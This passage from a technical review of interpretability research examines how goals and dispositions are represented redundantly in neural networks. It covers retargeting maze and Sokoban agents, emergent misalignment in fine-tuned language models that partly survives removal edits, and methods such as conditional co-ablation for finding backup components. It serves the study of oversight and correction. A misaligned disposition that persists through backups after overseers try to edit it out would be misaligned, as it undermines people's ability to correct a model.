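Eleven channels mark the same spot and look like parallel copies. Editing channel 55 alone can redirect the agent, without matching edits to the others. That edit tested whether researchers could install a target. To test for redundancy, they would have to blank one channel, then several, and measure how well the agent still found the cheese. The patching experiments replaced all eleven at once, so they provide no evidence about whether any channel compensates for another.

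### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

In a different set of experiments, Mini and colleagues edited all 128 channels together. Let A(cheese, s) be the layer's activations when the agent is at square s, and A(no cheese, s) the activations in the same maze without the cheese. The cheese vector is the difference between them at the starting square:

v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

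Subtracting v while the agent is still at the start gives

A(cheese, start) − v = A(no cheese, start)

At that square, the agent is therefore bound to act as if there were no cheese. But the same vector keeps working after the agent has moved. Across 100 mazes, subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The agent often behaved just as it did with the cheese hidden. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

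Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. A vector for the corner showed the opposite pattern. To make it, the researchers altered a maze so that an open path reached higher into the top right, then subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the altered one. Adding this vector to the activations on the original maze made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to head there.

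Redundancy could explain part of this asymmetry, since subtracting the corner vector may fail because something else in the network also directs the agent to the corner. A simpler explanation covers both vectors. The maze already contains cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector removes a signal that is present, while adding it only repeats that signal. The original maze has no path into the far corner, so adding the corner vector supplies a new signal, but there is none to subtract. In both cases, the edit that worked corresponds to a change someone could have made to the maze.

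The cheese vector's success is also weak evidence about how many copies the network has. The vector covers every channel in the layer, so subtracting it removes all the copies there at once.

### Where the cheese is and why the agent goes there

Editing the cheese channels changes where the cheese appears to be, but doesn't explain why the agent goes there. When Mini and colleagues patched in activations from a maze with cheese near the top right corner, the agent went to that spot. When the activations came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent tended to ignore the cheese's location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The edits seem to have left intact the mechanism that determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

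That deciding mechanism is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an objective, and the eleven channels only give it the cheese's location. An edit to the objective might make the agent walk past cheese whose location the channels still encode, or go after a different kind of object. Finding eleven copies of the cheese's location therefore doesn't show whether the mechanism that makes cheese attractive is in one place or in many.

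### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Several researchers have studied a kind of recurrent network that plays this game and carries activations over from one move to the next, which allows it to keep a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such an agent forms plans internally and that altering the plans steers it.

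Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, compared several things that probes could read from a network of this kind with 1.29 million parameters. For each, they changed the activations just enough to alter the probe's reading:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

Here h is the activation vector at one square of the board, p is the probe's direction, and α is the target reading. If the reading h·p is below α, the edit raises it to α; otherwise the edit changes nothing. The researchers applied the edit at every step and counted how often the agent did what the new reading implied. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

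| What the probe reads | Accuracy of the probe (F1, %) | Agent follows the edit, average (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box the agent will push | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next target is the most goal-like quantity in the table, and editing it had the least effect. The agent's moves may not depend on any stored record of its current target. But the probe for it was also the least accurate of the four, so it may have found the wrong direction.

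Even the edits to the boxes' directions could not make the agent push a box against a wall where it would get stuck. In a nearly empty level, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, it switched to a simpler route to the same target. The edits had changed the plan without changing what produced it. The network sees the board at every step, so it can work out a new route without having stored a spare one.

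#### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that these plans can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, 32 in each of three layers, and found 59 that they call path channels. A high value at a square in a path channel means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a certain direction. Twenty of these channels follow boxes, ten follow the agent, and the other 29 combine several directions.

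Each direction has between three and six box channels, some of which hold moves for the near future and others moves for later. For example, if one box has to cross a square to the right and another box has to go down through it afterwards, a long-term channel stores the downward move until the first box has passed. The short-term channel for "down" then becomes active at that square. Because the channels aren't simply copies, counting those that point in the same direction would overstate the redundancy.

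An ablation gives some evidence of how far the path channels can replace one another. At each step, the researchers erased what some channels had stored from earlier steps, then let the network recalculate those channels from the current picture. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, or 63% of them, reduced it by 41.3%, which is 72% of the reduction from erasing all 59. If most of the path channels had been spare copies, erasing 37 should have had a much smaller effect. This isn't conclusive, because a random selection might include every channel for some direction, and one wrongly placed box is enough to fail a puzzle. It also doesn't rule out copies among a few particular channels.

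Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tried this on 10,000 moves:

| Channels edited | Agent takes the new action (%) |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 |
| Next action, marked at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7 |

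The agent channels score lower because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Control is almost complete in the last two rows, but these channels hold only the next move, so editing them can move the agent one step to the left without changing where it is trying to go. The edits that control the agent more completely here have less to do with its goal.

#### Plans that wait behind other plans

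The Sokoban network also has a mechanism that resembles a backup. When a box can take two routes, the channels for the competing directions suppress each other until the stronger one shuts off the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but only one remained active after a couple of steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

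The suppressed route works much like the silent backup in the toy network, but it can also take over in an undamaged agent. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it, weaken it, and let an alternative emerge. We would therefore expect that if an edit removed one route, the agent would find another to the same target. This compensation would preserve the agent's ability to reach its target, but it wouldn't show that the network had stored the target twice.

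Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer because it builds plans internally and appears to assign values to them. But part of its objective is hard to find in the activations. The agent loses a little reward with every step, so it should favor short routes, and it generally does. Yet the path channels contain no measure of length. Plans grow a few squares at a time from the boxes and from the targets, and the agent favors shorter routes because their two ends meet first. It behaves as if it had the goal of keeping routes short, but this preference comes from the connections that extend the plans, so a search for an activation that encodes it would find nothing.

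### Agents that resisted retargeting

Researchers had less success with a transformer of about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and it earns rewards for many achievements. Probes that read the agent's activations could predict which achievement or item would come next, but so could probes that read only its input, so the activations may contain no separate record of a current goal. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

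Editing the parameters worked better. The researchers retrained copies of the agent to do one thing, such as hunting cows, and transferred the parameters that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 parameters was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. This shows that a small change can install a new pursuit, but it doesn't show where the old ones were or how many parts supported them. The researchers also suspected that they had only strengthened reflexes tied to particular goals, because they found no general mechanism for long-term reasoning that they could redirect to a new goal. They did not test for redundancy, and the failed steering is as consistent with an agent that has no goal representation as with one that has several.

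GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated grids, also kept to its original move when Arghal and colleagues copied activations from another grid at a single layer. When they copied between grids that called for the same move, the answer stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the copying itself did not disrupt the model. Because copying at one layer did not make the model switch moves, Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information behind its choice is distributed across layers.

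Information can be distributed across layers without existing in spare copies. In a transformer, later positions in the text can read from the grid's positions at every layer. Some may already have picked up the goal's location by layer 7, the earliest layer the researchers edited, in which case editing the grid's positions after that would be too late. The latest edit was at layer 23 of 24, which leaves almost no computation for it to affect. The model also writes out some reasoning before it answers, and it can read its chosen move from that text. A single chain of steps could therefore carry the goal's location to the answer, and edits at three separate layers could still miss it.

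The form of the information also changes as the model reasons. A probe of the whole grid was right about 75% of the time before reasoning and about 60% afterwards, while the accuracy of the best probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An edit just before the answer may therefore replace a move the model has already chosen without changing the goal.

Like the maze agent, GPT-OSS-20B showed signs of a competing goal. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some grids that had no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, removing every copy of the prompt's goal would still leave an agent that tends to move towards keys.

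### Broad dispositions in language models

A language model can also have a disposition, a tendency that affects its answers on many subjects. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful medical advice, then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. This raises the same question as the goal of reaching the cheese, whether one part of the network is responsible, though a disposition is not a goal in the same sense. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, and used them to suppress misalignment across models.

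Many components can still write to a single direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads that write to the misaligned direction in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned version into the original model and measured how far this pushed the original's activations at layer 23 in that direction. They ranked 368 heads in each version, and three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

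Next, they replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model while each fine-tuned version wrote its answers. The last column gives the average for ten sets of heads chosen at random from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers (%) | With the five heads replaced (%) | With random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
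| Extreme sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads clearly matter, but about a quarter of the misalignment remains in the financial and sports versions and well over half in the medical one. This is consistent with how much of the misaligned direction the heads account for. Copying all five into the original model produced roughly half of the full shift at layer 23 for finance and sports, but only about 22% for medicine.

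Haseeb and Tahir don't claim that their circuit is complete. The remainder could come from other heads or from the MLPs, which the fine-tuning also changed. They chose heads in a way that resembles the restoring experiment on the toy networks, so they would have missed any head that becomes active only when the five are removed. The results come from 144 answers per condition to nine prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

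Similarly, researchers first described refusal as a single direction, but Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that it involves several directions.

#### Enough to cause it, but not all of it

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to testing redundancy, because it both adds and removes the same activity. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. The differences in activations defined a subspace, a small set of directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

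When Nadaf added activity in this subspace to the original model, the share of misaligned answers reached 45.4% at the strongest dose he had planned to use. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. However, with the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data. The removal may have kept it from learning to play a bad adviser at all, rather than just keeping the advice from spreading to other subjects.

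When Nadaf removed the subspace after the misalignment had developed, while the model wrote its answers, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%). So activity in these directions is enough to produce the disposition, but most of the disposition survives without it. We would expect this if fine-tuning had also built other routes to misaligned answers. Nadaf notes that the removal may be a weaker intervention at this stage. It acts at only three of the model's 48 layers, so the layers in between and afterwards might also restore some of what it removes.

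Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the disposition out of the model's parameters after fine-tuning, and none worked. One edit was meant to clear the subspace, but when Nadaf derived the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what came back lay inside that subspace. Adding the same dose of activity as before was enough to bring back the misaligned behaviour.

Nadaf attributes this result, which looks like self-repair, to edits that targeted a part of the parameters with little to do with the disposition. In one of the other attempts, the part that Nadaf subtracted made up 0.3% of the total change from fine-tuning. If a behaviour survives an edit, a backup may have taken over, or the edit may have missed the mechanism.

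## Which tests find the backups that single removals miss?

Researchers usually look for important components by ablating them one at a time. For the attention heads in a transformer with L layers of H heads, this takes L × H ablations, or 144 for GPT-2 small. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that this approach assumes removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. That assumption fails when components are redundant, and several newer tests don't rely on it. The evidence for these tests comes from language models predicting a single token and small networks sorting numbers, not from agents with goals.

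### Removing several components together

The most direct test is to remove several components at once and compare the damage with the total from removing each one alone. Ye (2026) did this in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* with ten small transformers, trained to sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested on lists of eight to eleven. Each had four layers, with four heads and an MLP per layer.

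Ye checked a common shortcut that rates a component by its gradient, or how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in the component's parameters. Some components had large gradients but seemed to matter little when removed one at a time. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all such components from a model together lowered it by 43.8 points.

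The joint loss was about four times what the single removals predict, if the prediction is the sum of their losses, which is the natural choice. The ten models had 35 such heads, or about 3.5 each, so the single losses would add up to around 11 points. Ye gives the ratio as 14, but that compares the joint loss with the average single loss. The models also differed a lot. In one, the joint loss was 14 points and the average single loss was 9, which suggests no redundancy. In another, the single removals did no harm on average, but the joint removal reduced accuracy from 73% to zero.

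Part of the excess may come from how Ye measured accuracy. A list counted as correct only if every number was in its place, so removing either component alone could do too little damage to change the answer, while removing both did enough to make it wrong, even if neither component compensated for the other.

The logit difference between two names has no such threshold. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues used it to make the same comparison on GPT-2 small. It was 2.57 in the intact model, and they set the output of every removed head to zero:

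| Heads removed | Sum of the single losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group looks redundant when tested without the other. Removing both causes a loss nearly twice the sum of the single losses, whereas the losses from random groups of the same size roughly add up. It is hard to know which heads to remove together, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and the group in the last row has eleven members.

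### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from a set of primaries that the researcher already knows. They remove that set and look for components whose own removal now matters more than it did before. The procedure, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z.
2. Ablate each candidate u alone and record the change, δ(u) = z − z(u).
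3. Ablate the whole primary set S and record the new logits, z(S).
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change, δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S, u).

The score is the growth in the size of the candidate's effect:

growth(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

The function E turns a change in all the logits into one number. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gave that token, then

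E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

and the researchers average this over prompts. Likely tokens count for more. A change that raises every logit equally counts for nothing, because it leaves the probabilities as they were. The researcher doesn't have to say which answer is right.

Some invented values show why the score subtracts the effect in the intact model:

| Component | Size of effect, primaries present | Size of effect, primaries removed | Growth |
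|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Important head with another job | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by the middle column would put the unrelated head first. Ranking by growth puts the backup first.

With 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 runs over the prompt set, plus one run of the intact model. This took less than six seconds on one GPU. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads, it took six minutes.

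#### Why the intact network may not be enough

The proof in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup can look just like an irrelevant component in the intact network uses a network with the output

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

where w is the change that favours the right answer, and q is 1 while the primary is working and 0 once it is gone. The backup has activation b. An irrelevant component has activation n, which doesn't appear in the formula because nothing uses it. Both activations are 1 in the intact network, and ablation sets them to 0.

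While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating the backup nor changing b slightly has any effect. The same is true of n, the irrelevant component. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from those three quantities is the same for both. Once the primary is gone, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The output is still right, but ablating the backup now removes w, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

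Freezing would miss this backup too. Its activation is 1 before and after the primary is removed, so holding it there makes no difference. Removing the primary instead changes how much the rest of the network uses the backup. In the earlier toy network, the backup's own activity rose, so freezing revealed it.

#### Interactions

The growth has an exact interpretation. With a single primary s, define the interaction between u and s as whatever removing both does beyond the sum of the two single effects:

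I(u, s) = δ(u, s) − δ(u) − δ(s)

Here δ(u, s) is the change from removing both. The effect of removing u once s is gone is δ(u, s) − δ(s), so

δ(u | s) = δ(u) + I(u, s)

The change in u's effect is therefore its interaction with the primary. With three primaries, u has seven interactions: three with single primaries, three with pairs, and one with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures only their sum, so interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

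Parallel copies also interact this way, so high growth shows that a component matters more without the primary, but not that it was idle before. Because E squares the effect, a head that pushes harder against the right answer once the primary is removed would also rank high.

#### Results on GPT-2 small

Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups listed by Wang and colleagues rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, though Gong and colleagues emphasise the backups' threefold rise. The 133 heads include the negative name movers, which probably account for some of the change because they reduced the logit difference less.

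The researchers tested how well their ranking separated the eight listed backups from the other 133 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested the top eight heads from each ranking in two ways. In the freezing test, they removed the name movers, froze the eight heads and measured the further loss. In the completeness test, they added the eight heads to a circuit without backups and compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. A smaller gap between the two responses is better, and the gap was 0.47 before they added any heads.

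| Ranking | AUC | Loss when the top eight are frozen | Gap after adding the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Effect with the name movers removed, without subtraction | 0.758 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| The eight listed backups | – | 0.57 | 0.30 |

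Most of the improvement in AUC comes from comparing the two states. The same subtraction raised the gradient method's AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. The top of the ranking is less accurate than the AUC suggests, since only four of the eight listed backups are among the first eight heads, and about six are among the first twenty. Some of the other high-ranking heads may also be real backups, because the original list of eight used an arbitrary cutoff.

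The other two columns are harder to interpret. None of the gradient method's eight heads is a listed backup, yet freezing them did more damage than freezing the eight from conditional co-ablation, possibly because some of them are counterweights, which can lower the score when frozen without being backups. In the completeness test, the ranking with the smallest gap had only one listed backup in its top eight. That test also covers only the removal of the name movers, while the full completeness criterion covers every subset of the circuit.

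Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers, and it needs no ablation. It did nearly as well as conditional co-ablation at finding the backups. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.96. Someone who knows which heads the name movers are, or what they do, can therefore spot these backups in the intact model. The proof covers only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect, so these results don't contradict it.

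The main test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues found the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made another list using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.98 on this list, compared with 0.44 for single ablation.

The researchers also removed the name movers together with the eight heads they had selected, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the eight listed backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. The researchers call this a close match, which seems generous given that the gap was 1.24 with random heads.

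#### Other mechanisms and models

Support for the method is much weaker beyond the name movers. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads in turn, with three types of prompt for each. They froze each remaining head separately to measure how much of the repair depended on it, and compared that with the head's growth score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for the duplicate token heads. Some disagreement is expected because freezing misses backups whose activity doesn't change, but with a correlation this low, the score is a poor guide to which heads do most of the repair.

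The researchers also tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has listed the backups in these models, so the test was indirect. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads, which help the model continue repeated text, along with ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four heads along with ten random ones. But removing heads chosen by single ablation did more damage in three of the eight models, and a gradient method did slightly better on average. Removing important heads does damage whether or not they are backups, so the test provides only weak evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups in larger models.

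### Removing and restoring

A researcher who doesn't know any of the primary components needs a broader search. Chen and colleagues turned their combination of removing and restoring into a procedure for finding a circuit's connections. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in a detail such as a name.

For each connection, one test runs the model on the normal prompt and replaces the signal on that connection with the one from the altered prompt. It then does the reverse, putting the normal signal into a run on the altered prompt. It discards the connection only if the two effects together fall below a threshold. This roughly doubles the computation needed for the search, but trying combinations of connections would take much more.

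An ordinary search, which removes connections one at a time, can miss redundant ones because of the order in which it tests them. Suppose either of two connections is enough. Removing the first changes nothing, so the search discards it permanently. Removing the second would now matter, so the search keeps it. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the first instead, and the two resulting circuits would look equally faithful. Methods that use gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once would miss both, because each estimate assumes that the other connection still works.

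Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the naming task, choosing a later year, and matching a pronoun to its noun. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. With one search method and circuits of 5,000 connections on the naming task, pairs of ordinary circuits differed in about 510 more connections on average than pairs of combined circuits.

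The combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, so the researchers concede that it is hard to show directly that they are better. They are more useful for showing which parts could replace others. A connection found only by restoring belongs to an OR gate, one found only by removing belongs to an AND gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. These labels depend on how many connections each search returns. If the restoring search returns more than the removing search, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled as OR, so the researchers make both searches return the same number and assume that this is the right balance. Like restoring alone, the method can miss a silent backup.

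### Gradients that allow for compensation

Even single removals can be too expensive in a large model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model computes 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the difference between a component's values on the two prompts by the gradient, which here means how fast the output changes as that value changes:

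estimated effect = (value on altered prompt − value on normal prompt) × gradient

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. Researchers can then check the estimates by patching the highest-ranked components directly.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two situations in which the estimate is far too small. One occurs when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. A tiny change to the head's input then has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero, even though swapping in the value from the other prompt might redirect the head completely. Their correction recalculates the attention exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which adds less computation than two ordinary runs.

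The other situation involves self-repair. Suppose removing a component directly lowers a logit by 1.0 and later components restore 0.9 of it, so the total effect is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by 10%, giving 0.99 instead of 0.9, the estimated total effect is −0.01, a tenth of its true size.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradients that pass through that layer's contribution, and then average the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the layer that compensates reveals the component's direct effect. In one test, two of the three worst errors that this corrected involved neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects, as we would expect if compensation had hidden them.

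The full method, AtP*, is the gradient method that scored 0.665 on the backups in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues used only its layer-blocking part. The low score isn't surprising, because blocking layers helps to reveal a primary component whose loss others compensate for, while a silent backup may have no gradient at all. AtP* is also meant to approximate single patching, so even a perfect approximation would miss the backups that single patching misses.

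#### Repair inside one attention head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another form of self-repair, which can happen within a single head. A head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If we delete the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we delete both scores.

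Gradients fail here for the same reason. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j and gⱼ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the position's score is then

sⱼ × Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

summed over the other positions k. If every position with much weight carries the same information, the differences in the brackets are zero and so is the gradient, however important those positions are together. The redundancy in this case lies in the text and the information stored along it, so it is no evidence of a spare head.

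The correction by Edin and colleagues has three parts. They flatten the attention weights while calculating gradients, which brings in positions with different information and approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. They hold the normalising factors fixed so that rescaling can't hide a loss. They also halve the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the full gradient would count that input twice.

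They found this self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose for counting a case. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, their method averaged 2.13 on a score of how well circuits preserve the model's performance. The next best method with results for every task averaged 1.56. On the benchmark's other score, their method did about as well as existing methods.

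Flattening the attention assumes that a disturbance changes all the interacting scores together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, and the method will overstate a component's importance when the component affects only one of those scores. The method suits questions about what a group of positions does together, but it doesn't predict the result of removing one part and leaving the others free to respond.

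### Measuring the interactions themselves

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between the effects of removing a component and of restoring it is itself an interaction, this time between the component and everything that bypasses it. Finding it takes four outputs: one from each of the two prompts without any patching, and one from each with the component's value from the other prompt. Then

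effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

Removing one of two parallel copies has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. A negative interaction can therefore indicate redundancy that removal misses. For the silent backup, both effects and the interaction are 0, so this test can't find it either.

On 1,000 pairs of prompts for the naming task, restoring the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. The interaction was −2.28. This head ranked first among all heads by restoring and twelfth by removing. The four backups that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring and between 15th and 128th by removing.

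Ranking heads by restoring them has the opposite problem. Only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads makes the top 26, because these heads have little effect unless the rest of the circuit is also processing a repeated name.

The interaction also depends on the choice of prompts. The correlation between the rankings by removing and by restoring was 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the two names. It fell to 0.51 when the altered prompt named three unrelated people, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Some benchmarks barely test for interactions. Of 129 small transformers that researchers had built from hand-written programs, 99 had almost no interactions, so a method could do well on them and still fail to find redundancy in a trained model.

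Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured interactions between particular heads, meaning how much one head's effect changes when another is removed. Three of the four backups that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effects of some of the others changed when the name movers were removed. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

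This seems to conflict with the usual account of these eight heads. Wang and colleagues picked them by their direct effects and used average values as replacements, while Vaidyanathan's group measured total effects and used values from another prompt, so both results can be right. But they suggest that the list of eight is an imperfect standard for judging conditional co-ablation, or any other method that looks for heads whose effect grows.

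Measuring every interaction isn't feasible for large groups of components. A pair has one interaction, a group of three has four, and the eleven name movers and backups have 2,036. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations would guarantee accounting for every interaction, which is infeasible for models of current size. They suggest narrowing the search by grouping components with similar functions, though this requires identifying those functions first.

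### Finding a primary to start from

Conditional co-ablation avoids searching over combinations only because the researcher supplies the primaries, and the wrong primaries give useless results. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and total change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is below chance. Even removing the induction heads, which belong to the same circuit, gave only 0.36.

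Leaving some primaries out of the removed set does much less harm than including unrelated components. The AUC was still 0.94 when only one of the three name movers was removed, but it fell to 0.74 when all three were removed along with four unrelated heads. A researcher who is unsure about a component should therefore probably leave it out at first. After finding some backups, the researcher can add them to the removed set and scan again for more, reusing the measurements from the intact model.

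The first primary still has to be found. In the naming task, it was found through direct effects. But a component that acts only through others and has a backup can show neither a direct nor a total effect, as in the toy network with a relay, and a scan of single components then won't identify it. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primaries as a separate problem.

### States the network never meets

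The more components researchers remove, the less the network resembles the one they wanted to understand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the naming circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit added 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit was working, but once it was removed, they lowered the difference by 1.08, favouring the wrong name. A head's behaviour in a badly damaged network may therefore be poor evidence of its role in an intact one. When removing several heads together causes a large drop, part of that drop could come from the remaining heads reacting to signals they never received in training.

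Choosing a better replacement value removes some of this damage. Kadem and Zheng note that average values are less likely than zeros to produce unusual activations. The optimal ablation method of Li and Janson goes further and looks for the constant that disturbs the model's output least:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component held at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The paper proves that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average than the best constant. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice can't have a lower average loss than the best constant.

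There is no formula for a*, so researchers have to find it by gradient descent, starting from the component's average value. The best value for one component also depends on which others are missing. Recalculating the constants for every possible circuit would be impractical, which rules out searches that remove one connection after another. Li and Janson instead adjust the constants and the choice of connections together.

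Optimal ablation makes the damage easier to interpret, but it doesn't expose backups. Later components can still respond to the ablation, so the least harmful constant tends to be one for which they compensate well. In the toy network with a silent backup, the best constant for the primary is 0. The backup then gives the right output on both inputs, so the primary's measured importance is zero.

The choice of replacement value seems to matter less for conditional co-ablation. Its AUC was 0.94 with zeros, 0.97 with averages, and 0.96 with resampled or random values. Gong and colleagues did not try optimal constants.

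## Does redundancy mean a located goal is not in control?

The worry that redundancy raises for anyone looking for a network's goal comes down to a short argument:

1. When researchers remove the component behind a language model's prediction, later components often compensate.
2. Some of those components can supply the right answer without the missing one.
3. The parts of a network that carry an agent's goal have backups or copies of the same kind.
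4. An agent with a second source of its goal may go on pursuing that goal after someone edits or removes the first.
5. So a goal representation that researchers have located may not be the one in control.

Experiments on many language models support the claim about compensation. Spare answers are less common, since much of the measured repair comes from rescaling or weaker opposition. However, some backup name movers in GPT-2 small seem to supply one.

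Redundancy does not show that a located goal has no control. How much control the goal has depends on what the second source of the behavior is. If it is a backup that stays inactive until someone interferes with the located goal, the goal has sole control until then. If it is a parallel copy, the two share control from the start.

### From one word to many actions

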